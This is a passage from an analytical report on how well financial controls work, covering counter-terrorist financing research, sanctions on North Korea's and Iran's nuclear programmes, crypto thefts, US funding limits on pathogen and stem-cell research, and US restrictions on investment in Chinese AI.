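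These effects are large, and Davis notes that they contradict most earlier writing on the subject. She also says clearly that they do not show that the laws caused the decline. There are several reasons to be even more sceptical.

Signing a treaty is a weak indicator of what a government does. UN monitors found that many states claiming a legal basis for freezing assets had no clear one. Countries that did not sign also had to act, because Resolution 1373 required every UN member to outlaw terrorist financing. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore not the same as comparing countries with controls to countries without them.

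The timing is a bigger problem. States could sign the convention only from January 2000 to December 2001, and those that joined later did so by accession. If the variable uses dates of signature, as Davis says, it changes for every signatory within those two years. In those years and soon after, governments also tightened airport security, shared more intelligence, invaded Afghanistan and arrested many al-Qaeda members. Davis acknowledges that other counter-terrorism policies may have affected the outcome, but her model cannot separate their effects from those of the financing laws.

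This matters most for the 64% figure. ITERATE shows a decline in transnational attacks over the period, and Davis does not mention adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year. She could easily have attributed to the convention a decline that would have happened anyway. The objection is weaker for the 14% figure, because the total number of attacks in the GTD rose after 2001. Davis also found that leaving out Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, where much of that increase occurred, made little difference.

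### Results that do not fit

If financing laws reduce terrorism, they should work best in countries whose regulators are good at enforcing them. Davis tested this by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of signing vary with the quality of regulation. The World Bank score that she uses runs from −2.5 to 2.5, and the headline figures of 14% and 64% apply to a country with a score of zero. Her coefficients imply the following changes in the number of attacks after signing:

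| Quality of regulation | All attacks (GTD) | Transnational attacks (ITERATE) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (−1) | 31% fewer | 52% fewer |
| Middling (0) | 14% fewer | 64% fewer |
| Strong (1) | 6% more | 73% fewer |

The transnational figures fit the theory, since better-regulated countries saw larger declines. But when all attacks are counted, most of them domestic, signing coincides with more attacks above a score of about 0.7. Davis suggests that under financial pressure terrorists may turn to softer targets, where more people get hurt. That might explain more casualties, but it less obviously explains more attacks. Another possible explanation is that well-regulated countries had more cheap, home-grown attacks after 2001 for reasons unrelated to finance. Davis reports similar overall results without the interaction.

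Another odd result is that, in Davis's GTD model, countries that receive more remittances (the money that migrants send home) have fewer attacks. Mascarenhas and Sandler had earlier found that remittances increase terrorism, and took this as a sign that some of the money reaches terrorists. Davis suggests that the money may relieve the poverty and grievances behind some terrorism. This is plausible, but it means that money flowing into a country can both increase and reduce terrorism, and a country-level model has trouble separating the two effects.

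Davis's figures for lethality, meaning deaths per attack, look like a mistake. She reports declines of 29% in the GTD and 37.5% in ITERATE, which she gets by reading coefficients of 0.712 and 0.625 as ratios. But according to the notes to her tables, these two models are linear, so a coefficient of 0.712 would mean 0.712 more deaths per attack.

The notes may themselves be wrong. The same column has a coefficient of 1.001 for earlier attacks. In a linear model, that would mean each earlier attack adds about one death to every later attack, which is absurd. A ratio of 1.001 would be reasonable. Either way, the lethality figures can't be relied on until Davis clarifies them.

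The study is a conference paper, and no journal version seems to have followed. Davis's journal article on the subject, *Understanding the Effects and Impacts of Counter-Terrorist Financing Policy and Practice* (2024), is a separate work and gives no comparable estimate. It states that after twenty years there is little consensus on what these policies have achieved and little empirical evidence on whether or how they work. That describes the state of knowledge more fairly than the 64% figure does.

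### Organisations and self-funded attackers

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different people. Neumann's argument and Oftedal's data are strongest for small cells that need only a few thousand dollars and can earn it themselves. Limodio studied organised groups, several of which had their own charities. Davis found a larger effect on transnational attacks, which are more likely to involve paying for travel, documents and support in another country.

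An organisation is exposed to financial controls in ways that an individual is not. It has to pay its members regularly, and often their families too. It needs money from people it doesn't know well, and has to get that money to places where it has no income. If a payment fails, members may leave or an operation may be delayed. A man who lives on his wages and attacks people in his own city with a knife has none of these problems. Limodio cites Europol, the EU's police agency, as saying that lone attackers can often pay for stabbings themselves, but that attacks with firearms or explosives require more money.

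It is reasonable to infer from several imperfect studies that financial controls constrain organisations but mostly fail to constrain self-funded individuals. The effect on organisations remains uncertain. Limodio's results suggest that organisations with more money carry out more attacks, and Davis's are compatible with controls having reduced cross-border attacks. Neither study shows how much of a group's money a typical bank rule removes.

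Controls also have to suit the organisation they target. In Pakistan, the extra money came from local donors, often in cash, and groups used it for attacks in the same city, so checks on international transfers would have missed it. Supervision of charities might have caught some of it, and Limodio identifies weak supervision as a main reason why Pakistan was on FATF's "grey list" of countries under closer monitoring when he wrote. But supervision risks hindering charities, most of which do useful work. Limodio found that areas with more charities had smaller increases in attacks at Ramadan, once he allowed for how many of the charities used cash, and he thinks the services they provide may be the reason.

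If controls have pushed terrorism away from organised, cross-border attacks and towards cheap local ones, they may have done a lot of good. The attacks of September 2001 required training, travel and months of preparation, and they killed nearly 3,000 people. Most self-funded attackers kill far fewer, although some cheap attacks, such as the Madrid bombings, have also been very deadly. Counting attacks would miss this benefit, because ten stabbings would count as more terrorism than one large bombing.

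### What small payments can reveal

RUSI's argument that financial records can be more useful for intelligence than for freezing money also addresses the criticism that small attacks are too cheap for the controls to matter. A record of a $50 payment may be valuable evidence even though freezing the payment would be useless.

This is a good defence of financial intelligence, but financial intelligence helps much more once the police have a suspect. A bank with millions of customers can't treat every van rental as a warning sign, and if Oftedal is right, most European plotters' payments looked like everyone else's. When investigators already have a name, the same records can quickly lead them to other members of the network.

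The reply also changes the purpose of the controls from taking money to gathering information. A rule that gathers information doesn't need to take a particular share of anyone's money, so Pol's 0.1% figure is not an objection to it. But such a rule stops an attack only if the police act on the information in time, and there is no good public count of the plots stopped using financial intelligence.

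### Decentralised finance and weak enforcement

Recent trends make terrorist financing harder to stop. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) found that financing has become more decentralised, with a larger role for regional hubs and self-financed cells. Groups combine older methods, such as cash couriers and hawala, with online payments, crowdfunding and crypto-assets. The report drew on contributions from more than 80 jurisdictions and over 840 submissions from companies, academics and think tanks.

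FATF also sees a growing threat from lone individuals, who are often young. They raise small sums from legal income and petty crime, and sometimes through social media or features of online games. Attackers with racial, ethnic or political motives do little visible spending as they prepare. Countries also disagree about which of these attackers' groups to list as terrorist, and a bank cannot freeze a group's account if the bank's own government has not listed the group.

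These findings are compatible with Oftedal's and extend the pattern well beyond Europe. But they come mainly from governments and firms describing what they have seen, so they can't show whether the controls caused the change. Cheap online payments and the spread of propaganda would also have made it easier for people to act alone.

FATF also found that 69% of the jurisdictions it assessed have serious deficiencies in pursuing terrorist financing cases. This is another reason to doubt Davis's use of a treaty signature as a measure of control, because many countries have the laws but rarely convict anyone under them.

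Supporters of the controls can argue that results have been modest because most countries have never applied them properly. This is partly true, particularly for organisations that can raise money in a country with weak enforcement and spend it elsewhere. But the rules are more than twenty years old, and countries have been under pressure from FATF for most of that time, so a realistic estimate of what the controls can achieve should assume the enforcement countries actually provide. Better prosecution would also do little about self-funded attackers, who have no financier to convict.

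The 69% figure does not show how much terrorism results from these failures. *Consequences of Assessments of Effectiveness for Counterterrorist Financing Policy* (2016) argues that this kind of assessment has encouraged governments to keep expanding the rules. Assessors check whether countries have adopted and applied each measure and recommend more of whatever is missing, but they seldom ask whether the measure reduces terrorist activity. According to the article, the policies have had some effect on terrorism, but it is unclear which of them are useful.

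## What financial sanctions have done to nuclear and missile programmes

The threat of sanctions has probably kept some governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way. North Korea has continued testing long-range missiles despite nearly twenty years of sanctions. This record only partly supports the expectation that governments can cut off funding for a nuclear weapons programme much more easily than for a bomb plot. A nuclear weapons programme needs large plants, thousands of workers and years of spending, whereas most bomb plots in Europe cost less than $10,000.

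### What a state has to buy abroad

Foreign governments cannot freeze the wages that a state pays its scientists, soldiers and builders in its own currency, and the state can also order people to work. Land, concrete and electricity are usually available at home, as is uranium if the country has mines. The state needs foreign currency for what it cannot make or mine, which typically includes precision machine tools, electronics and some specialised materials. Many of these goods also have civilian uses. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) describes networks of intermediaries that buy such "dual-use" goods for weapons programmes.

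Sanctions can hardly touch what the state pays for at home, which may be most of the programme.

Suppose a weapons programme costs the equivalent of $2 billion a year, and the state earns $3 billion a year in foreign currency. If the state had to pay for everything in foreign currency, controls that took just over a third of its earnings would leave it unable to cover the cost. But if foreign goods make up only $300 million of the cost, controls would have to take more than 90% of its earnings to have the same effect. The earlier feasibility condition still applies, but the relevant cost is only that of the foreign goods, and the available money is everything the country earns abroad.

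The real figures are secret, so nobody can do this calculation for an actual programme. The example also assumes that the government would spend its last foreign currency on weapons. A government that has to win elections would find this hard once fuel and medicine ran short. A dictatorship can put weapons first and let its people bear the loss. If it does, sanctions may greatly harm the population before they affect the programme.

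A programme's foreign spending can also shrink over time. A country that can't buy a component has a strong reason to learn to make it, and after a decade of sanctions it may need few goods that are hard to get. If so, sanctions should be most effective early, perhaps before the programme has started.

### Governments that never start

Counts of successful sanctions leave out governments that decided against a weapons programme because they feared sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that most of the success of sanctions has come from deterring these governments. According to Miller, the threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws requiring sanctions and the United States began to impose them regularly. From then on, a rational leader considering a programme had to take the likely harm from sanctions into account. Leaders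 whose countries depended heavily on the United States for trade or defence had the most to lose and were deterred. The governments that went ahead anyway were mostly inward-looking and had little to lose, and sanctions on them usually failed.

Counting only imposed sanctions can greatly understate how well the policy works. Suppose ten governments are interested in nuclear weapons, and eight of them depend on the United States. Those eight decide that the risk of sanctions is too great. The other two start programmes, come under sanctions and carry on. The count would show two attempts and no successes, even though the policy prevented eight programmes out of ten.

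Governments rarely announce that they have been deterred, so this argument could be used to excuse any failed policy. Miller tests it using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of US sanctions against nuclear programmes, and detailed studies of South Korea and Taiwan. If the theory is right, dependent countries should have become less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the late 1970s, and the countries that came under sanctions should mostly have been insulated ones. Miller finds support for the theory in all three sources. He also concludes that since the late 1970s sanctions have been ineffective at halting programmes already under way.

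In a roundtable that the academic forum ISSF published on Miller's later book, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on American sanctions "convincing and supported by a significant body of evidence".

It is still uncertain how much of the decline in nuclear programmes is due to sanctions. Countries that depend on the United States for their defence are vulnerable to its threats, but they also have less need for their own nuclear weapons because its large arsenal protects them. Other things changed at around the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export rules later that decade. Few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate these influences statistically.

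The sanctions in Miller's study are also much broader than financial controls, covering both economic and political measures. Allies such as South Korea and Taiwan probably feared losing American protection most. A government that could threaten only to freeze bank accounts should expect less deterrence than Miller found.

Miller's data end in 2000, when few countries could offer a substitute for American trade and support. A government that can now turn to China or Russia may fear American sanctions less, and by his theory would then be harder to deter.

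The theory also implies that ties to the outside world can make a country less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with civilian nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Their reactors attract monitoring that could reveal a weapons programme, and they have more to lose from sanctions. A country under permanent sanctions has already lost most of what new sanctions could take away.

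### Few countries enforce the rules well

Sanctions on a weapons programme depend on banks and companies around the world, and most countries apply them poorly. FATF rates countries on both their laws and their results. As of April 2025, only 26 of the 194 countries it and its regional partners had assessed, or 13%, were fully compliant with Recommendation 7 on asset freezes, while 79 were largely compliant and 89 were partially compliant or not compliant. Just over half of the assessed countries therefore had at least most of the laws they need.

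Results are much worse, with only 16% of countries highly or substantially effective at applying the sanctions. The figure was 45% among FATF's own members, which include most large economies, but 10% among the 156 members of its regional partner bodies. A weapons programme can reach other countries' financial systems through a single weakly supervised one, so the average matters less than the worst performers with good links to the rest of the financial system.

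Many governments have hardly looked for proliferation financing. Nearly half of those that answered FATF's questionnaire did not confirm whether they were vulnerable to it, and six more concluded that they were not. Some pointed out that they had never found a case, but that is weak evidence of safety if a country has not searched for one.

Cryptocurrency is another gap. As of April 2024, three quarters of countries complied only partly or not at all with FATF's rules on crypto-assets and the firms that handle them, according to WorldECR's *FATF warns of global gaps in controls against proliferation financing* (2025).

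All these ratings measure outputs. Better ratings would probably make it more expensive to pay for foreign components, but they would not show whether North Korea had built fewer missiles.

### North Korea's sanctions and its helpers

North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. The Security Council passed ten main resolutions between then and 2017. They froze the assets of people and organisations linked to the weapons programmes, required countries to expel North Korean bankers and close their offices, and barred them from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory. Countries had until December 2019 to send home those already working there.

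The banking restrictions have had some effect. According to FATF, the number of countries hosting North Korean bankers fell from 14 in 2016 to four, partly because host countries enforced the rules. But more than 50 banking representatives were still working abroad in mid-2024. From 2023 until at least mid-2024, those in Russia and in a neighbouring country that FATF does not name handled transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

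Some of North Korea's trade is also legal. In the first half of 2024, wigs and false eyelashes made up nearly 60% of its exports to the same unnamed neighbour. UN sanctions do not ban their purchase, although the North Korean companies that make the wigs belong to organisations on the UN's sanctions list.

Political support for the sanctions has weakened. By June 2025 the Security Council had not added a name to its North Korea sanctions list for almost a decade. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel of experts that monitored violations. Many governments had relied on the panel's reports to assess their own risks. Later that year, a treaty promising closer banking and economic ties between Russia and North Korea came into force. A single permanent member of the Council can therefore end the monitoring of sanctions while helping the target avoid them.

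Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, then set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to do similar work outside the UN. The team isn't a neutral observer, because its members all want the sanctions enforced and supply much of its information, but it is probably the best public source. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) describes the team's first study of North Korean hacking as one of the most comprehensive available.

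MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), shows how little the 2019 deadline achieved. It estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned their government between $450 million and $800 million in 2025. The government takes 80–90% of their wages. Most of the workers are in China, and a growing number are in Russia, where some build military drones. Their total number is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 35,600 to 101,280 people in at least 17 countries.

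### Replacement income from theft

Cryptocurrency theft has become a larger source of replacement funds for North Korea. MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) attributes at least $1.19 billion of thefts in 2024 to the country, counting only those that member governments could attribute with high certainty. In February 2025 North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit according to FATF, or $1.4 billion according to MSMT. Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) reports that the US State Department estimated the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion.

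A much bigger theft followed on 29 October 2026, when hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Two days later the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group it also blames for the Bybit theft, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* puts the country's thefts at $7.4 billion for 2026 so far and $12.8 billion since 2017. TRM sells tools for tracing stolen crypto-assets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but its figure for the Binance theft is close to other sources' figures.

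The response to the Binance theft was unusually successful. Governments and companies froze more than $2.7 billion of the stolen money, and by mid-November the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of that, according to CBS News' *FBI says it's recovered $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance*. This is an interception rate of over 40%, compared with Pol's estimate of 0.1% for criminal money in general.

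Even so, about $3.6 billion was out of reach, more than North Korea had stolen in all of 2025. To cut its takings from this one theft to $2 billion, the authorities would have had to freeze more than two thirds of it. That would have been difficult because, according to TRM, the thieves still held $2.4 billion in crypto-assets that have no issuer to freeze them. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that the Justice Department said in November the group was still laundering money.

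Stolen money is worth less to North Korea than money it earns openly, because it has to convert the stolen crypto-assets into ordinary money or find suppliers who accept them. It relies on foreign brokers for much of this work. MSMT found that North Korea had laundered money from thefts or from its IT workers abroad through at least fifteen Chinese banks. North Korea needs these intermediaries partly because of sanctions, and they presumably take a share. But MSMT also found that North Korean officials had used cryptocurrency directly to trade military equipment and raw materials, which avoids some of the cost.

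North Korea's income from theft is also irregular. According to TRM, five thefts account for $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen. Without the Binance theft, North Korea would have stolen about $1 billion in 2026, roughly half as much as in the year before. Better security at a few large exchanges might reduce the weapons programme's income more than many additional checks by banks.

### Missile tests and bargaining

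It is difficult to say how much of this money pays for weapons. The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* reports that the hacking group's revenue could be funding nearly half of North Korea's banned weapons programmes. Nobody outside the North Korean government knows what these programmes cost, so this is at best an informed guess. The article's claim that crypto theft now brings in far more than Russia does also seems doubtful. The Korea Times' *North Korea has every incentive to keep stealing crypto, analysts say* (2026) cites an estimate that North Korea has earned $22 billion since 2022 from supporting Russia's war in Ukraine. That would be around $5 billion a year, although some of it may have come as goods.

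The Binance theft alone was equivalent to 22% of North Korea's gross domestic product in 2025, according to The Korea Times. If the programmes' foreign purchases cost a few hundred million dollars a year, the wages of North Koreans working abroad might cover them even without the thefts.

North Korea has not stopped its nuclear and missile programmes. It carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017. On 31 October 2024 it launched a new intercontinental missile, the Hwasong-19, which reached an altitude of about 7,000 km. FATF notes that this was the country's eleventh intercontinental missile test since it announced a five-year military plan in 2021.

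These tests show that sanctions have not stopped the programme, but North Korea might have built more weapons, or built them sooner, if it had been able to buy components openly and borrow from foreign banks. I expect that losing so many banking contacts was enough to cause some delay, but nobody has a credible estimate of how much.

Adam Farrar, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told The Korea Times that the stolen money and closer ties with Moscow and Beijing give Kim Jong-un less reason to compromise on nuclear weapons. In October 2026 eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed their support for the sanctions, and the North Korean foreign ministry replied that pressure would not change the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A government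 that was suffering badly would probably give the same answer, so the tests and the income are better evidence of the sanctions' effect than the ministry's statement.

### Iran's oil and its nuclear bargain

Iran had much more to lose from sanctions than North Korea because its economy depended on selling oil. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear programme in 2006, after Iran refused to stop enriching uranium. Enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, can produce fuel for power stations or, if taken further, material for bombs.

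The hardest financial pressure on Iran came in 2012. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, the SWIFT payment-messaging network disconnected many Iranian banks, and American law threatened foreign banks that handled Iran's oil payments. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly half, and it could not freely spend much of the remaining revenue, which was stuck in accounts abroad.

Iran kept enriching uranium throughout this period. It had a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, when the UN sanctions began, and about 19,000 by late 2013. It changed course through a deal in 2015, agreeing to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and to keep only a small stockpile, in return for relief from sanctions.

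Financial isolation very probably helped bring about this agreement, but it was not the only cause. In 2013 Iranians had elected a president who promised to end the country's isolation, and the United States had given up its demand that Iran stop all uranium enrichment. Without that concession, the same economic pressure might have produced no deal.

The United States left the agreement in 2018 and brought back its own sanctions. Iran's oil income fell sharply again, but this time the programme expanded. Iran began to exceed the agreed limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60% in 2021, which is technically close to the roughly 90% normally used in weapons. By mid-2025 it had more than 400 kg of uranium at that level. Severe financial pressure therefore preceded both Iran's largest concession and its fastest progress towards weapons-grade material. The outcome seems to have depended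 on whether Iran believed that concessions would bring lasting relief.

Miller (2019) likewise recommends prompt and meaningful sanctions relief, with clear rules about what business is legal and perhaps government guarantees for exporters. Otherwise, banks may stay away after the sanctions end, leaving the target with little in return for its concessions. He also suggests that governments should sometimes lift sanctions unrelated to nuclear weapons, which means giving up leverage in other disputes.

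According to FATF, Iran also got around its isolation with help from businesspeople abroad, currency exchange houses and allied armed groups such as Hezbollah, which has its own international network of businesses. The UN's financial sanctions on the nuclear programme lapsed in October 2023, although several countries kept their own. The UN sanctions returned in September 2025.

Iran's programme since then provides little evidence of what sanctions can do, because Israel and the United States had bombed its main enrichment sites in June 2025, three months before the UN sanctions returned. Any later delay in enrichment may be due to the bombing, and any later concession might result as much from fear of further attacks as from lost revenue.

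### Why determination weakens the advantage of high cost

Sanctions seem best at deterring governments that have only a moderate interest in nuclear weapons and close ties to the countries threatening sanctions. They have probably delayed some programmes, but nobody has measured by how much. There is little evidence that they can stop a determined government without a deal, and a deal can collapse when one side leaves it, as happened with Iran.

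High cost helps to deter governments from starting these programmes, because leaders must give up more of other things to pay for them. It is less of a weakness once a government has decided that its survival depends on the weapons, because it will then give up a great deal. North Korea's leaders can spend whatever foreign currency they still have on missile parts, even if this leaves the country short of food and fuel. What the programme buys abroad may then cost quite little compared with everything the state can earn, borrow or steal.

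A state can also replace lost funds in ways that few private organisations could. It can train hackers for years, send tens of thousands of workers abroad and keep most of their wages, or sell weapons to an ally at war. A powerful ally can also weaken the sanctions. A state funding frontier AI training could have many of the same advantages, whereas a company has to persuade investors that the project is worth the money.

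## What happened when money was withheld from lawful research and from Chinese AI

A funder can stop paying for lawful work without finding hidden accounts or proving a crime, but the work can continue if someone else pays. US limits on funding for risky pathogen research stopped some projects for years, because one agency supplied most of the money and nobody was eager to replace it. Limits on embryonic stem-cell funding set American scientists back at first, but universities, donors and state governments soon paid for much of the work. Restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI have had no visible effect on what Chinese developers can spend, since most of their money comes from China.

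### Pathogen research that depended on one agency

Gain-of-function research changes a pathogen to give it new or stronger properties. Supporters say it helps the world prepare for pandemics, while critics fear that an accident could start one. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for studies that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists with other funding to pause too, but had no power to make them.

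Most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. NIH's exact share is unknown because nobody publishes a budget for this small field. NIH had funded both flu studies that started the controversy in 2011. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said the pause had stopped 21 projects, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a 2017 New York Times article. NIH later exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS.

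No other funder is known to have taken over the remaining eleven. Companies had little reason to, because the research led to no product they could sell. Universities depend on NIH for much of their other research, so they would have been reluctant to seek private money for work the agency had just paused. The pause did not restrict foreign governments. A Chinese state laboratory in Harbin had published a controversial flu study in 2013.

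NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. In early 2019 the journal Science reported that reviewers had approved two flu projects led by the scientists in Wisconsin and Rotterdam whose work had caused the controversy. The pause delayed projects by several years, but it is weak evidence of what a permanent withdrawal of funding would do, because the government had wanted time to write better rules and still thought some of the research worth funding.

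### The 2025 order on dangerous biological research

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. It also suspends funding for such research in the United States until the White House issues a new policy. The order is broader than the 2014 pause, which named three kinds of virus, because it can apply to any infectious agent or toxin.

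The order also uses grants to influence work that the government does not fund. Recipients of federal life-science grants must certify that they do not take part in or fund dangerous research abroad that breaks the order's policies. Violators can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. If a university receives $400 million a year in such grants, accepting $2 million from a foundation to join a banned project abroad could cost it up to $2 billion. Ordinary grant conditions leave a laboratory free to find another donor, but few universities would take that risk under this order.

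NIH told grant recipients to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025, and Science reported in July that the agency had suspended dozens of pathogen studies, including work on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House 120 days, until early September, to write the new policy, but it had not appeared by the end of the year. Scientists and their universities therefore had to guess which projects the government would eventually consider dangerous.

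This uncertainty probably stops more work than a count of suspended grants would show, because cautious universities will drop borderline projects on their own. It may also stop useful work that poses little danger, which the count doesn't measure either.

### How stem-cell scientists found other money

Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Obtaining them usually destroys a human embryo a few days old. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos, so a private company, Geron, helped pay for the first isolation of human embryonic stem cells in 1998.

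On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Bush said more than 60 lines were eligible, but only about 21 became available to researchers.

This decision opened federal funding for the field for the first time, although people often remember it as a ban. NIH's spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from about $10 million in 2002 to $42 million in 2007. But the government withheld money for newer lines, and the field would probably have had a larger budget without that limit. Scientists with private money could still create new lines and study them.

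Using private money was inconvenient because scientists could not use federally funded equipment for the ineligible lines. Some universities bought second sets of microscopes and incubators or built separate laboratories. Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in San Francisco, moved to Cambridge in England in 2001. Douglas Melton stayed at Harvard and used private funds to create 17 new lines, which he began giving to other scientists in 2004.

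*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) gives the best estimate of the overall effect. It compares publications and citations in American stem cell research with those elsewhere, before and after the policy. It estimates that American output was 35–40% lower than it would have been without the policy. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. It later shrank because output recovered among scientists at elite American universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

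The limit caused a substantial setback even though it left private research legal. Elite universities could raise money from donors and afford duplicate equipment, whereas a scientist at a smaller university might have had to leave the field. The limit therefore affected who did the research as well as how much was done.

### California's stem-cell bonds

In November 2004, 59% of California voters approved Proposition 71, which let the state borrow $3 billion for stem-cell research. The measure created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine to award the money, with priority for work that could not get federal funds. Spread evenly over ten years, the $3 billion would come to $300 million a year, about seven times what NIH spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2007. That ratio overstates the difference because not all of California's money went to embryonic cells, but the state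 clearly became a major funder. Connecticut, New York and several other states set up smaller programmes.

California's money came too late to explain the recovery that Furman and colleagues found after 2003. Lawsuits prevented the state from selling the bonds until 2007, although loans paid for some earlier grants. Private donors and foreign partners seem to have mattered more at first, and state money later made the field less dependent on federal funding.

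Patients and their families helped win this support. Michael J. Fox, the actor with Parkinson's disease, backed the California campaign, as did many groups representing people with diabetes and spinal injuries. Pathogen research has few such supporters. People who benefit from pandemic preparation usually don't know it, so a similar campaign for gain-of-function research is hard to imagine.

President Obama lifted the limit on federal funding for research on newer stem cell lines in March 2009, but California's institute kept operating, and in 2020 voters narrowly approved another $5.5 billion for it. The limit had helped to create the institute, and the field probably ended up with more public money than it would have without the limit.

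### How the American investment programme works

The American government restricts private investment in Chinese AI, since it had no grants of its own to withdraw. In August 2023, President Biden ordered the Treasury to create the Outbound Investment Security Program, and its rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They cover American investment in AI, semiconductors and quantum technology in China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

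The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) explains that Congress had already considered similar controls for a 2018 law on foreign investment, but weakened or dropped them, partly because of pressure from business.

Officials do not review each deal. An investor has to make a reasonable inquiry into what the Chinese company does and then decide whether the rules forbid the deal, require a report or do not apply. For AI, the answer depends on what the company's systems are for and how much training compute they used. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) gives the reporting threshold, and Pillsbury's *Prohibited and Notifiable Transactions*, a law firm's guide, summarises the conditions for a ban:

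| Rule for the investor | Training compute of the company's AI system | Use of the system |
|---|---|---|
| May not invest | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if trained mainly on biological sequence data | Intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use |
| May invest, but must report it | More than 10²³ operations | Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots |

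Meeting either the compute test or the use test is enough. Investors have 30 days after completing a deal to report it. The compute threshold for reporting is low. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed it in 2020, with about 3 × 10²³ operations. The threshold for a ban is a hundred times higher, and independent estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, somewhat above it.

The rules apply mainly to equity, joint ventures and new operations in China. They cover a loan only if it gives the lender rights like an owner's, such as a share of profits or a seat on the board. They exempt publicly traded shares, and stakes of up to $2 million in investment funds. An American venture firm may not buy 10% of a private Chinese start-up that has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the start-up later lists in Hong Kong, the firm can buy its shares on the market, as long as it gets no special rights.

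These exceptions fit the programme's purpose, which is to stop active American investors from helping Chinese developers, not to cut off all American money. The Treasury says that American investors often bring management advice, contacts, prestige and easier access to further funding as well as capital. A pension fund that buys listed shares brings little of this. But passive money is still useful to a developer, and the Congressional Research Service asks whether the exceptions let Americans contribute to Chinese technology with military uses.

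### A new law and a proposed ban on all AI developers

Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, or COINS Act. The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered, and hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies. It also lets the Treasury add technologies by regulation, as Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025) explains. The Act's provisions last seven years.

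The Act did not immediately change the existing regulations, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). The Treasury must issue final new regulations by 13 March 2027, and the compute thresholds above remain in force until those regulations take effect.

The Treasury's proposal, published in October 2026, would abolish those thresholds. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that Americans could no longer make a covered investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, however small the system or harmless its purpose. The proposal calls such systems "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 directed agencies to use that term in certain documents. The term would cover even ordinary robots, self-driving vehicles and applications that run on another company's model.

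The Treasury argues that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* (2026) reports that developers can now improve a model with synthetic data (training data that another model produces) and with further training after the main run. A company with a modest main training run might therefore have a very capable model.

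An investment made in April 2025 shows another weakness of the current rules. The Californian venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million round in the Chinese-founded company behind Manus, an AI agent built on other developers' models. The news site Semafor reported that Benchmark's lawyers had concluded the rules did not apply, partly because the company had not trained its own model, and that the Treasury had asked Benchmark about the deal. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore. Under the proposal, a company that "enhances or extends the capability" of someone else's model would count as a developer. The proposal could also cover an offshore company run mainly from China.

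The wider ban would be easier to apply, because investors would no longer need to find out how much compute a start-up had used. But it would forbid many investments with no obvious military importance. In 2024 the Treasury rejected a rule covering the whole AI sector, saying the economic impact would be significantly greater.

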